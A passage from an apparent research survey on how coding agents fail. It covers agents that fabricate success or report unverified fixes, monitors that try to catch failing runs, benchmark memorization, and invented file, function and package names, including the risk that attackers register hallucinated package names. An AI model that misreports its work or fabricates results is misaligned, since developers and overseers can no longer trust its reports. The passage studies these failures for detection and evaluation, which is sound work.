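Of the fabricated successes, 84% began at or after the point of no recovery, and the median one began exactly at that point. The researchers conclude that failure leads agents to fabricate success, rather than the reverse. The timing fits this explanation, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent that begins to fake a result usually stops working on the real one, and annotators may place the point of no recovery there as a result. *CodeTracer* adds some support, reporting that on the kinds of task none of its five models could solve, agents often fabricated evidence,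 presented placeholder output as real results or stopped early.

False claims also occur in ordinary development work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026; not the SWE-agent team) examined 435 reports that agents gave developers in real sessions. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. This figure is not comparable with the 26% of failed runs, because it includes honest mistakes and claims that go beyond the evidence, as well as fabricated success, and the sample covers work of all kinds.

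In one of their cases, a developer reported that tables were missing from a database. The agent added code to create them and said that this "ensures tables exist". After a restart, the same errors returned. The routine that created the tables was discarding every SQL statement because each block of SQL began with a comment. This was an ordinary bug, and the agent had made the edit it described, but it had claimed a result that it had not verified.

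*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, suggests that agents' admissions of failure are more trustworthy than their claims of success. Nine final reports conflicted with the record of the run, and all of them claimed completion, while none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reported that its finished program produced the required output on both of its development cases, but the file it submitted differed from every version it had run.

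### Spotting a failing run while it is still going

If the decisive error comes early, a monitor that reads the run as it happens might catch it in time. The Terminal-Bench researchers tested an automatic monitor that saw only the steps so far. With little information about the task, it flagged 18.2% of the failures. When they also gave it the task's requirements, it flagged 28.8%.

Giving the monitor the task requirements helped most with errors that look normal when only the agent's actions are visible, such as a correctly configured directory in the wrong place. Recall for false premises rose from 15% to 32%, and for ignored requirements from 3% to 22%. Recall for obstacles in the environment barely changed, from 38% to 42%, because a blocked agent usually produces visible errors whatever the task.

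Even the better monitor flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before the point of no recovery, depending on the setup, and mostly confirmed failures that had already happened. The flags it raised once a run was beyond recovery were fairly reliable, with 82% correct, and it raised false alarms early in only 2% to 3% of successful runs.

Other studies report much better predictions, but a monitor can score well just by recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two tasks from Django, a web framework. An agent solved one task in nine of ten attempts and the other in one of ten. A predictor that uses only these rates will rank a failed run as riskier than a successful one 90% of the time, counting ties as half. When it compares two attempts at the same task, it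 can do no better than chance. Early in a run, the monitors the team tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55 on comparisons within a task, where 0.50 is chance. They improved later in the run, when a correct prediction could save less.

Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, found the same in 147,002 runs on repository issues. After 20,000 tokens, 87.5% of runs in their main dataset had executed a test command, yet the monitors still scored about 0.50 within a task. In 216 of the 224 settings they compared, letting the agent continue solved more tasks at lower cost than restarting.

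These results are compatible with a decisive error early in the run. The matplotlib run lost its chance of success during a file search, and the text of that step may have looked fine. Shen and colleagues could measure the loss because they ran an average of 331 continuations for each failed run, which would be too expensive for a developer trying to rescue a single run. In an offline calculation, restarting at the points the researchers identified raised the expected success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%. Restarting where a language model had marked the first mistake lowered it slightly.

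A trained monitor may still save some of the tokens used by failed runs. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) combines a monitor that stops runs with a method for passing partial progress to the next attempt. Srinivasan and colleagues report that the system reduced token use by 14.6% to 20.4% when set to stop no more than about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. At a more aggressive setting, giving the new attempt the edits from the stopped run raised the share of tasks solved from 66.6% to 71.8%. Restarting without those edits gave 66.8%, so nearly all of the improvement depended on keeping them.

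## Code written from memory of a project

In the astropy run, Gemini correctly guessed the HTML class and its `write` method, probably from memory of the project's public code. A model trained on public repositories can fill in much of what it has not read, and its guesses about famous projects are often right. They are wrong more often when a project is new or private, or has changed since the model was trained.

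### Why guesses are often right

A language model learns to predict the next token of its training text, which includes much public code. A famous project appears many times in that text, in its own repository, copies, tutorials and programs that import it. If an issue mentions Django's database models, a path beginning with `django/db/models/` becomes a likely continuation even if the agent has not listed any directories.

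The model produces names for an unknown project the same way, but it can draw only on general conventions, such as a folder named `tests` or a file named `utils.py`.

An agent's memory of a project does little harm if the agent checks it against the code. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* describes an agent that had to stop Django from overwriting a user-defined method. After listing the repository, the agent searched `django/db/models/` for the method's naming pattern and found the faulty code almost at once. When Django's files and classes were renamed, the agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to submit the same patch. In the original repository, the agent apparently remembered where to search, and the search confirmed its guess.

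### Naming the buggy file from the issue alone

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) measured what models know about a project before they open it. Ten OpenAI and Anthropic models from 2024 and 2025 received the name of a project and the text of an issue, and had to give the path of the file that needed fixing. They saw no list of files and no code, and could not run commands. An answer was correct only if it exactly matched the path of a file that the developers had changed.

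The averages in the table are simple means of the ten models' published scores. The last column leaves out issues that contain a file path or an import statement.

| Python tasks | Number | OpenAI o3 | Average of ten models | Average without paths or imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 67% | 59% |
| Other tasks from the full SWE-bench | 200 | 69% | 64% | 57% |
| Newer issues in the same projects | 217 | 59% | 50% | 39% |
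| Issues in seven other popular projects | 245 | 55% | 50% | 37% |

In the paper's chart, the best score on the other popular projects was 56%, by Claude 4 Opus, although the abstract gives 53%. Scores were lower still on a set of C# tasks and a set of refactoring tasks, but both sets make poor comparisons. The C# tasks use a different language, and the refactoring tasks have instructions of about 15 tokens, while a typical issue in SWE-bench Verified has 451.

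Liang and colleagues infer that models have memorized particular benchmark tasks, which would explain why models do better on the benchmark than on newer issues in the same projects. They also infer a second kind of memorization, a bias towards the benchmark's 12 projects, which would explain why models do better on those projects than on others.

The figures support the first inference better than the second. If the models knew the 12 projects unusually well, they should also have an advantage on newer issues in those projects. But they scored 50% both on those issues and on the other popular projects. Their advantage seems to lie in the older issues, which had more time to enter the training data along with their fixes. The seven other projects include NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, which models probably also know well, so the comparison is weak evidence about obscure projects.

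The researchers ran two further tests of whether the models remembered the fixes themselves. In the first, they deleted the functions that the developers had changed and asked the models to write them again from the issue, the function names and the rest of the file. They then measured what share of the five-token sequences in the answer also occurred in the developers' version. For Claude 4 Opus, the overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on newer issues and 13.9% on the other popular projects. Hints in the issue text can't easily explain this gap, because there are usually many ways to write a function, but the functions may have differed in length or difficulty between the sets.

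In the second test, the models saw only the code that came before each change and had to continue it. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed block exactly in 31.6% of the Verified tasks, the highest share among the eight models. The researchers did not run this test on other projects, and some changed blocks may be single lines that a model could predict without having seen them.

### Other explanations for the scores

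An issue can itself reveal which file is faulty. About 27% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified mention the path of the faulty file, but the share is nearly the same for newer issues and for the other popular projects. When Liang and colleagues removed these issues, the models' average advantage on Verified over newer issues grew from 17 to about 20 percentage points, so explicit paths do not account for the gap. However, the filter used simple rules and left in class names and error messages, which can be almost as revealing.

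*SHERLOC* (Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) removed more of the hints by taking away the model's search tools and the list of files, and by masking every file and module path in the issue. Qwen3-235B's first choice still recovered 57.86% of the files that needed changes, averaged over the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The team read 50 of the successful answers and found that the model relied on well-known libraries and programming interfaces, or on distinctive error messages that pointed to one module. The paper attributes most of the result to familiarity with widely used projects, and does not treat it as direct evidence that the model had memorized individual tasks.

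Results in the same experiment varied widely by project. Recall was 87.5% on requests and 85.3% on scikit-learn, but 33.3% on pylint and seaborn, which the team describes as less common. This fits the idea that models guess better on familiar projects. But projects also differ in size and in how clearly their file names describe their contents, and the experiment does not separate these effects from familiarity.

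Conventional file names are a serious alternative explanation. One scikit-learn issue quotes a call to `linear_model.RidgeClassifierCV`. From that call, a programmer who had never opened the project could guess that the class is in a folder or file named `linear_model`. The comparison with other popular Python projects partly controls for this, because those projects follow similar conventions.

The sets may also differ in difficulty. Liang and colleagues compared project size and issue length for SWE-bench Verified, the C# tasks and the refactoring tasks, but not for the newer issues or the other popular projects. The quality screening for SWE-bench Verified may have favoured clearer issues, which could explain why models did slightly better on it than on the rest of SWE-bench. Screening explains less of the drop from 64% on the rest of SWE-bench to 50% on newer issues, because neither of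 those sets was screened that way. Newer issues could still be harder for another reason, such as files that moved after the models were trained.

Memory might also explain why agents read so little. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 inspected only one file in 53.8% of the Verified tasks it solved. But many of these tasks need only a small fix in one file, and the issue often points to it.

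Li and colleagues tested whether agents could cope when the relevant code was harder to find. They routed imports through chains of extra files, renamed the file that needed the fix, placed misleading near-copies beside it and moved constants into separate files. The share of tasks resolved, averaged across eight models, fell from 66.8% to 49.8%. A human programmer would find the altered projects harder too, so the drop does not measure reliance on memory.

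### Disguising a familiar repository

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* tries to remove what a model might recognise without changing the task. Its researchers altered SWE-bench Verified in four ways:

- They reworded the issue.
- They renamed the project's own files, modules, classes and functions. `QuerySet`, for instance, might become `LedgerSuite`.
- They changed the order of definitions within files.
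- They rewrote code near the bug so that it looked different but behaved the same.

The last two changes applied only to files or code that the reference patch touches. The renaming was consistent throughout the project and the issue text, so a class name in the issue still matched the code. A translator restored the original names in the agent's commands, so everything ran on the real project. Names from Python and outside libraries stayed the same.

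| Version of the task | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Issue reworded | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| Names changed | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| Definitions reordered | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
| Code rewritten | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four changes | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

Of the four changes, changing the names lowered scores the most for all three models. With all four changes applied, the largest loss was 14.4 points, from a fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The team ran that model only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage into training data.

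The new names might hurt even an agent with no memory of the project, because `QuerySet` suggests a set of database queries and `LedgerSuite` suggests nothing useful. To check whether the changes simply make tasks harder, the team ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks dated after the model's release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise.

This result favours the memory explanation, but the test is small. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini solved about a quarter fewer tasks with the disguise. The same proportional drop on the new tasks would have been four or five of the 19, and ordinary variation between runs could hide a drop that size. The number of actions offers some further support, since it rose by 76% on SWE-bench Verified and by only 8% on the new tasks. However, an agent may explore hard tasks at length with or without a disguise.

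The experiment does not fully separate learning from memorization, because the disguise removes the advantage of both. One model might have memorized the fix for a Django bug, while another had learned how Django is organised, as a regular contributor does. Either kind of knowledge can make a benchmark score misleading about projects the model has never seen, but only memorized fixes make it misleading about other issues in the same project.

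The team's preliminary experiment comes closer to separating the two. A model received a task's identifier and a small part of the issue, and experts revealed more of the issue in rounds. After each round, they checked whether the model had produced details of the task that were not in the prompt. Each model showed some recall on more than 65% of tasks, but that recall includes the names of affected files and functions, which a model might infer. For more than 18% of tasks, the models recalled parts of the patch or details of the tests, which general knowledge of a project can't easily explain.

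### Projects newer than the training data

The owner of a repository is harder to guess from convention than a file name. A GitHub address consists of an owner and a project name, which often have no obvious connection. In the security study *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic only a project's name and asked for the command that downloads it, repeating the request 100 times for each model and project. The models had no search tools in this test.

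The models gave the wrong owner in 0.9% of answers for five projects from 2013 to 2018, and in 92.4% for ten projects from 2025. These are averages for two small groups, with no projects from the years between, so they don't show how the error rate changes from year to year. The groups also differ in popularity. The older projects had between 184,000 and 343,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, while most of the recent ones had between 8,000 and 51,000.

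Differences within the 2025 group suggest that age matters separately from popularity. Claude Opus 4.5 always named the right owner for two projects from January and February but never for the four from late November and December, one of which had more stars than either early project. Spira and colleagues attribute the gap to whether a project was in the models' training data.

A wrong owner in a command is a false reference, like an invented package name. But the error rate for owners can't be used to estimate how often agents invent functions in a patch, because an agent working in a repository can list the files and read the definitions, and the surrounding code gives it more information than a project name alone.

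The researchers also tested coding tools that can search the web. In one set of runs, three models used Cursor's command-line agent to download five recent projects, and 1,381 runs produced a usable address. The address was correct in 93.4% of these runs when the agent had searched the web first, compared with 0.9% when it hadn't.

Agents did not always search when they needed to. In a separate comparison on the ten projects from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in just 31% of its runs, and those were the only runs it got right. Four of the other five models searched in 59% to 99% of runs and made errors in 1.5% to 8%.

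### Memory of the wrong version

A model can also remember code that used to be correct, such as the `strict` argument in the earlier example. The training text for a famous project covers many versions, and a tutorial or code fragment may not specify which one it uses. The model therefore sees more correct names for a famous project than for an obscure one, but also more outdated names.

Outdated code can also reach a model during a run, for instance from a search index that nobody has refreshed. *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* (Weng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of outdated code on two models. It used 17 cases from five Python projects (click, flask, httpx, requests and rich) where a commit had changed the arguments of an internal helper function. The models had to complete code that called the helper. Depending on the condition, the prompt included the current definition,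 the one from just before the change, both or neither. No prompt indicated which definition was current.

When the prompt contained only the old definition, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote an outdated call in 15 of the 17 cases and GPT-4.1-mini in 13. With only the current definition, neither model wrote any. With both, outdated calls were much rarer than with the old definition alone, and the order of the two definitions made no overall difference. With neither, the models wrote no outdated calls, but only 1 of 17 completions passed. The old definition therefore led the models to write calls that matched an earlier state of the project, which missing information alone did not do.

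Weng and colleagues present these figures as an upper bound. They prompted two small models to use the retrieved code and complete a piece of code in one pass, with no way to look anything up. They checked the calls by matching text patterns instead of running them. An agent working in a live repository can open the current definition, and having that definition mostly prevented the error in this experiment.

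Given no definition, the models rarely produced the right call, even though Flask and requests are among the best-known Python projects. This also suggests a limit to what models remember. Internal helpers probably appear in far fewer tutorials and programs than public functions do. The evidence about memory is weak, though, because the prompts may have contained too little to show which call was wanted.

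*BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tests the version problem in full agent tasks. For 178 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the researchers installed a newer version of a library but left the project's code as it was before its developers adapted to the change. The agent has to find the affected code and update it. Imitating existing calls can fail here because the repository itself contains outdated usage.

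With GPT-5.4, the Codex harness resolved 44.4% of these tasks under its default prompt and 48.6% under a prompt that encouraged web search. The same web-search prompt raised its score by 19.4 points on issues that need scientific or engineering knowledge. Access to migration guides and documentation apparently did not solve most of the problem. Chen and colleagues report that agents often struggle to turn what they find into changes that fit the installed version. The scores do not separate failures caused by code for the wrong version from those caused by missed call sites or faulty logic.

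### What this means for measured fabrication rates

If an agent remembers correct names from famous projects, a fabrication rate measured on those projects may underestimate the rate on new or private ones. An agent that writes a call without reading the definition might get it right in Django but fabricate one in a company's internal code. The errors about repository owners and the uneven results across projects in SHERLOC both make this plausible.

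The effect could be smaller than those results suggest, because agents may read more when they recognise less. In the disguised repositories, 81.6% to 83.6% of the additional actions by the two models analysed in detail were navigation, searches, reading and small trial runs. More reading should prevent some invented names. A model also has no older versions of an unfamiliar project to remember, so outdated calls could become rarer even as invented ones become more common. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to search for unfamiliar owners, which shows that agents don't reliably look up what they don't know.

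None of these experiments tests the inference directly, because none compares invented functions and arguments in patches for familiar and unfamiliar projects. They count files located, tasks resolved, repository owners or outdated calls. Tamoyan and colleagues note that isolating the effect of familiarity would require repositories that a model has demonstrably never seen. A direct test would run the same agent and harness on famous and unseen projects of similar size and difficulty, then check every reference in the patches against the code. It would also need to count invented references separately from those that were valid in an earlier version, since familiarity may affect the two in opposite directions.

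## References to files, functions and packages that do not exist

A false reference is easier to detect than other kinds of fabricated code, because a program can check whether the name exists. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched thousands of agent runs for commands that relied on something missing, and built a tool that finds such commands before they run. Their results, together with an earlier count of Python errors, suggest that false references slow agents down but rarely determine whether a task succeeds.

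### False calls in 4,398 runs

The team started from 80,036 public runs of SWE-agent on issues from Python projects. They kept at most one failed and one resolved run per issue, which left 3,560 failed and 838 resolved runs with 120,801 commands. They searched the commands for errors, either from the program the agent ran or from SWE-agent's file editor. Two of the researchers compared each candidate with the state of the project just before the command, and a third settled disagreements.

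In 9,595 cases, the command was based on a false assumption about its environment. The paper's term for this is a hallucinated tool call ("false call" for short). In one example, the agent imported `env` from a module that exports only `Env`. In another, it imported `textual.src` from a project whose code is in `src/textual`.

| What the command wrongly assumed | False calls | Share |
|---|---|---|
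| A path given to the file editor | 3,469 | 36.2% |
| A file, path or working directory in another command | 688 | 7.2% |
| A module or package that Python can import | 2,346 | 24.5% |
| A function, class or other symbol | 1,677 | 17.5% |
| The format of one of the harness's commands | 1,220 | 12.7% |
| The file open in the editor, or its length | 191 | 2.0% |
| The version of a dependency | 4 | under 0.1% |

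Wrong files and paths make up 43.3% of the total, and missing modules and symbols 41.9%. Nearly all the rest are mistakes about the harness, which are weak evidence of how well the agent knows the project.

These figures don't measure fabricated code. An agent may try a likely path to see whether it exists, and a package may be real but missing from the environment. Many false calls also occur in scripts that the agent writes to reproduce a bug, and those scripts may not end up in the patch.

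Shan and colleagues followed 1,606 episodes from the first false call to measure how many steps and tokens the agent needed to run the intended command successfully. They left out editor errors because agents rarely repeat a failed editor command. In 1,120 episodes, the agent succeeded after a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens. In the other 30.3%, the agent never ran the command successfully, continued for a median of 18 steps and eventually failed the task. The false call need not be the reason, since an agent may also drop a command that it doesn't need.

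### Why failed runs contain more false calls

At least one false call occurred in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of resolved ones. Failed runs were nearly twice as long, so they had more chances to make a false call. Dividing the paper's counts by the number of commands shows how much of the gap remains after accounting for length.

| | Failed runs | Resolved runs |
|---|---|---|
| Commands per run | 30.1 | 16.1 |
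| False calls per run | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| False calls per 100 commands | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| Of these, about files and paths | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Of these, about modules and symbols | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Of these, about the harness | 1.3 | 0.2 |

Failed runs had 2.5 times as many false calls per run as resolved runs, but only 1.3 times as many per command. At the resolved runs' rate per command, failed runs would still have had about 1.9 false calls per run because they were longer.

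About half of the remaining difference comes from badly formed commands. SWE-agent rejected 1,220 of these in only 101 runs, about 12 per run, almost all in failed runs. Without these commands, the rates differ by about one false call per 100 commands. For modules and symbols, the category closest to fabricated code, the two kinds of run have similar rates.

Each false call adds steps to a run, and a hard issue can cause both long runs and wrong guesses, so run length is not a neutral factor. Shan and colleagues found the same pattern among issues that had both a failed and a resolved run, so issue difficulty does not fully explain it.

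The runs come from 2024. Nebius, a cloud company, produced them as training data, mostly with Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B models that it had fine-tuned on earlier runs, according to its paper *Scaling data collection for training software engineering agents*. One of these models solved 19.2% of a 50-task sample from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that newer models have saturated. Only 16.7% of the 80,036 runs resolved their issue.

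Newer models probably make fewer false calls. Shan and colleagues applied their detector to 475 runs by Qwen3.8-27B and found a false call serious enough to block in 79 of them, or 16.6%. Of the older runs, 43.9% contained a false call of any kind. The figures are only loosely comparable, because people confirmed the older false calls by hand while the detector misses some, and the tasks probably differed.

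### Python errors in eight other agents

*Beyond Final Code* (Chen, Ma and Jiang, 2026) counted the Python errors in 3,977 runs by eight agents on SWE-bench Verified. The agents date from October 2024 to January 2025 and solved between 44% and 65% of the tasks. Five had a named model, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 or Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The last column of the table gives the share of distinct errors that appeared more than once in the same run.

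| Error | Usual meaning | Occurrences | Recurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModuleNotFoundError | No module has this name | 1,053 | 14.0% |
| TypeError | Wrong argument or type of data | 992 | 18.1% |
| AttributeError | The object has no such method or attribute | 841 | 13.8% |
| ImportError | The module exists, but the name in it does not | 462 | 18.4% |
| NameError | Nothing defines this name | 256 | 15.9% |
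| SyntaxError | Python cannot parse the code | 163 | 34.4% |
| FileNotFoundError | No file has this path | 88 | None |

All the errors in the table except TypeError and SyntaxError point to a missing name or file. These occurred 2,700 times, about 41% of all errors of the 32 most common types. Failed imports were the most frequent, followed by missing names and then missing files. The false calls that Shan and colleagues found through program errors follow the same order of frequency. Missing files look rare here because Chen and colleagues counted only Python errors, while most of SWE-agent's wrong paths showed up as messages from its editor.

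Unlike the hand-checked false calls, the counts include every error in the output, even those that aren't the agent's fault. If an agent reproduces a reported AttributeError in order to fix it, for example, that error is counted.

Agents usually dealt with missing names on the first attempt. Only 14% of ModuleNotFoundErrors recurred within a run, compared with 58% of the errors that Django raises when data breaks a database rule. An agent can see exactly what is wrong from a message such as `No module named 'x'`, but it may need to understand the whole schema to resolve a database error.

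Agents resolved 54.6% of the tasks in which they met at least one error, about the same as the 54.4% they resolved when they met none. The rate was highest, at 58.6%, with one or two errors, perhaps because those agents had at least run their code. It fell to 37.2% with 11 to 15 errors and to 22.6% with more than 20. As with false calls, runs that are already failing tend to be longer and collect more errors, so the decline doesn't show that errors caused the failures.

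Agents rarely submitted a patch with a false reference that had already caused a Python error during the run. Chen and colleagues looked for errors that appeared during the run and returned in the tests, and found only 51 matches, including 16 failed imports or missing attributes. Of 1,832 unresolved tasks, 1,521 had a parsing or runtime error in the test logs, and the team concludes that agents misjudge their own patches. But a test can also raise a runtime error because the original bug is still there.

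### Checking a command before it runs

Shan and colleagues built StateMirror, a detector that sits in the harness between the model and the terminal. It identifies the assumptions behind a command and checks each one against the project without running the command.

The paper defines a false call with sets. Let a be the command and s the state of the environment just before it runs, including the files, the installed packages and the current directory. φ(a) is the set of assumptions that a makes, and ψ(p, s) is a check that returns true or false for an assumption p in state s. The false assumptions are then

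H(a, s) = {p ∈ φ(a) : ψ(p, s) = false}

and the command is a false call if H(a, s) contains anything.

To find φ(a), StateMirror parses the command. If the command runs a Python script, StateMirror also parses the script into an abstract syntax tree, a structured representation of the code that separates, for example, an import statement into the module and the names it requests. One of the paper's examples comes from dvc, a tool for managing versions of data:

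1. The agent submits a script that contains `from dvc import DVC`.
2. From the syntax tree, StateMirror extracts two assumptions: `importable(dvc)`, that Python can import a package called `dvc`, and `symbol_defined(dvc, DVC)`, that the package offers something called `DVC`.
3. It finds the `dvc` package, so the first assumption is true.
4. It searches `dvc/__init__.py`, the file that determines what the package offers directly. The file neither defines `DVC` nor imports it from elsewhere, so the second assumption is false.
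5. H(a, s) contains `symbol_defined(dvc, DVC)`. StateMirror flags the command and returns a warning about the missing symbol. Running the script would have raised an ImportError.

Paths work similarly, but the assumption depends on the operation. Reading a file requires the file to exist, whereas creating one usually requires only its parent directory. If StateMirror cannot work out a value without running the code, it drops the assumption, and if a check is inconclusive, it allows the command to run. This design avoids false alarms but misses some false calls.

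### How well the detector works

The team tested StateMirror on 2,508 commands from failed runs of four agents. People had labelled 1,401 of these commands as false calls. In the table, precision is the share of flagged commands that were false calls, and recall is the share of false calls that the method flagged. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
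| StateMirror | 0.940 | 0.722 | 0.817 |
| StateMirror without the checks, flagging every assumption | 0.579 | 0.979 | 0.728 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus as judge | 0.694 | 0.535 | 0.604 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex) as judge | 0.640 | 0.542 | 0.587 |
| Kimi K3 as judge | 0.771 | 0.445 | 0.565 |
| Linter | 0.211 | 0.025 | 0.045 |

The LLM judges did worse than simply flagging every command would have. Because 56% of the 2,508 commands were false calls, flagging them all would have given an F1 of about 0.72, compared with 0.604 for the best judge. The judges received a condensed description of the project and could not search it, so they had to guess whether a name existed, much as the agent had. Their median judgement took 14.5 to 17.7 seconds, compared with 1.5 milliseconds for StateMirror. A judge with search commands might do better, but it would be even slower.

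Every command in the test came from a search for error messages, so the sample doesn't resemble an ordinary run, in which most commands are sound. StateMirror's precision remained high in a live run on 385 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It flagged 50 of the 3,829 commands it checked, and 46 of those 50 failed when they ran.

Most of the 390 false calls that StateMirror missed had assumptions the tool never extracted, such as the arguments of a library function or the options of a command. Its recall was 0.532 on false calls from resolved runs, largely because many of them involved temporary files or attributes that exist only while a program is running. StateMirror would probably also have missed the wrong call in the astropy run, `self.data.get_str_vals(col)`, because the method exists and finding the extra argument requires knowing what kind of object `self.data` is.

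Shan and colleagues replayed 79 of the Qwen3.8-27B runs up to the flagged command, blocked that command and let the agent continue with the warning. They compared each result with the original run, in which the command had gone ahead.

| Average per task | Command allowed | Command blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 739 seconds | 623 seconds |
| Steps | 56.0 | 52.7 |
| Tokens | 805,000 | 709,900 |
| Tasks resolved | 48 of 79 | 48 of 79 |

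Blocking the commands saved 15.8% of the time and 11.8% of the tokens but resolved no additional tasks. Each setting had one continuation per task, so the comparison could have missed a difference of a few tasks in either direction. Still, we would expect this result if agents can fix these errors themselves. The terminal would have reported the missing name a moment later, so the warning only saved the agent time and tokens. These savings apply only to affected runs. Averaged over all 475 runs, they come to about 16,000 tokens per run.

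In a separate test on 100 false calls, agents responded to the warnings by replacing 95 of the calls with a command that no longer had the problem. In four of the five failures, the agent replaced the missing symbol with a similar name that the package didn't have either.

### What linters and type checkers can see

Programmers had tools for finding false references long before coding agents. A linter usually checks one file at a time and does not open others to confirm that an imported function exists, so the linter in the comparison above found only 35 of the 1,401 false calls.

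Type checkers such as Mypy and Pyright follow imports into other files. To check a call, they need the type of the object the code is using, which they get from type annotations in the code, from separate files called stubs that describe a library, or by inference. Pyright infers more than Mypy, which helps it find wrong attributes and types.

Python also lets a program decide at run time which names exist. This invented class looks up any unknown attribute in a dictionary:

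```python
class Settings:
    def __init__(self, values):
        self.values = values

    def __getattr__(self, name):
        return self.values[name]
```

If `values` contains `timeout`, then `settings.timeout` works and `settings.time_limit` fails. A type checker accepts both because `__getattr__` can take any name. Programs can also build names from strings, load modules from a configuration file or add methods to a class after defining it. Web frameworks such as Django create many attributes this way, so a checker without special support for the framework can miss names that don't exist or report correct ones as errors.

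To examine these limits, Miranda-Pena and colleagues manually reviewed 200 failures from each of three Python benchmarks and judged what a static tool could have found. All the failures involved error types that they count as library hallucinations.

| Benchmark | Flagged by Mypy or Pyright | Flagged for the right reason | Detectable in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
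| Odex | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

Counting every flag as a success overstates how many faults the tools find, because about four in five flagged cases on Odex had a warning about something other than the actual fault. The last column gives an upper limit on what better tools could catch, based on the annotators' judgement. Those tools would mainly need to track how data changes as a program runs. In the pandas library, for example, selecting one column of a table returns a different type of object from selecting two.

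One of their examples passes a list of coordinate pairs to NumPy's `random.choice`. The function and the argument both exist, but the function accepts only one-dimensional data. NumPy's type descriptions don't record the number of dimensions, so neither checker reports an error.

On Odex and BigCodeBench, more than 30% of the failures came from unclear tasks, such as a prompt that asked for a "dataset" without specifying the type. Four older or small models (Claude 3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Granite 3B) wrote the code from single prompts, without a repository to consult. The percentages may not apply to newer models, but the limits on static checking do, because they come from Python itself.

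### Reading a model's internal state

Another approach is to look for signs of fabrication in the numbers inside a neural network. *CoHalLo* (Jia, Sang et al., 2025) trained small code models such as CodeBERT to classify generated code as hallucinated or sound. It then trained a probe, a simple network that extracts particular information from a larger one, to reconstruct the code's syntax tree from the classifier's internal state. The probe recovers only part of the tree, and comparing that part with the real tree shows which parts of the syntax influenced the classifier. The method ranks the lines of code accordingly.

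The top-ranked line was hallucinated in 42.5% of cases, and the top five included a hallucinated line in 73.6%. The probe examines the classifier, so it provides no evidence about the information encoded in the model that wrote the code. CodeBERT's input is limited to 512 tokens, which is enough for a function but far too little for a project. A method like this can learn to recognize suspicious-looking code, but it cannot determine whether `Store` has a method called `find_by_email`, because its input doesn't include the definition of `Store`.

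### Invented packages

Researchers have studied invented package names more than any other false reference, partly because public registries make them easy to check. The best-known study, which Spracklen and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, tested 16 models from 2024. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) summarises its results: 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The 2026 paper also tested five frontier models from that year and found rates from 3.63% to 5.02%. The worst models have improved a great deal, but the best still invent packages about as often as the best did in 2024.

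An attacker can register an invented package name and publish malicious code under it, which anyone who follows the model's suggestion will install. All five models in the newer test invented the same 104 names, so an attacker could predict some of the names that models invent.

The published rate is much higher for Rust. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, gave six models 2,794 programming tasks and checked 48,494 references to crates (Rust packages). They classified 22.23% of the references as invented, with rates ranging from 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 26.9% for Claude 4 Opus. Larger models did no better than smaller ones from the same family.

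This rate is probably too high. According to Zheng and colleagues, 45.47% of the supposed inventions are real modules that the models mistook for crates. The most frequent is `thread`, which belongs to Rust's standard library. But the search patterns they describe would also match correct code. A program that begins with `use std::thread;` can then call `thread::spawn`, and the search would count `thread` as a crate. The list of invented names also includes `duration`, which matches a standard type, and `myenum`, which looks like a type defined in the program. The study shows that models use many names that are not crates, but it does not measure how many of those uses are wrong.

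Python poses a similar problem, because a package and the module it provides can have different names. For example, a program that needs the package `PyYAML` imports `yaml`. Early versions of *The Range Shrinks* counted the import names of real packages as package names, but its later version corrected this error.

In all these studies, models wrote code outside any repository. An agent that fixes a bug in an existing project mostly uses packages the project already has, and it can read the list of them. In Rust, naming a crate in the source code does not download it; the programmer must also add it to a separate file. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent's patch depends on an invented package.

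Checking whether a package exists does not catch low-quality lookalikes that are already on the registry. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, combined a lookup in Python's package registry with a classifier based on a package's name and registry data. Half of the names their system flagged were existing lookalikes of well-known projects. A lookup alone would have accepted them, including `pil`, which resembles the import name of the image library Pillow.

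### Correct references in a wrong patch

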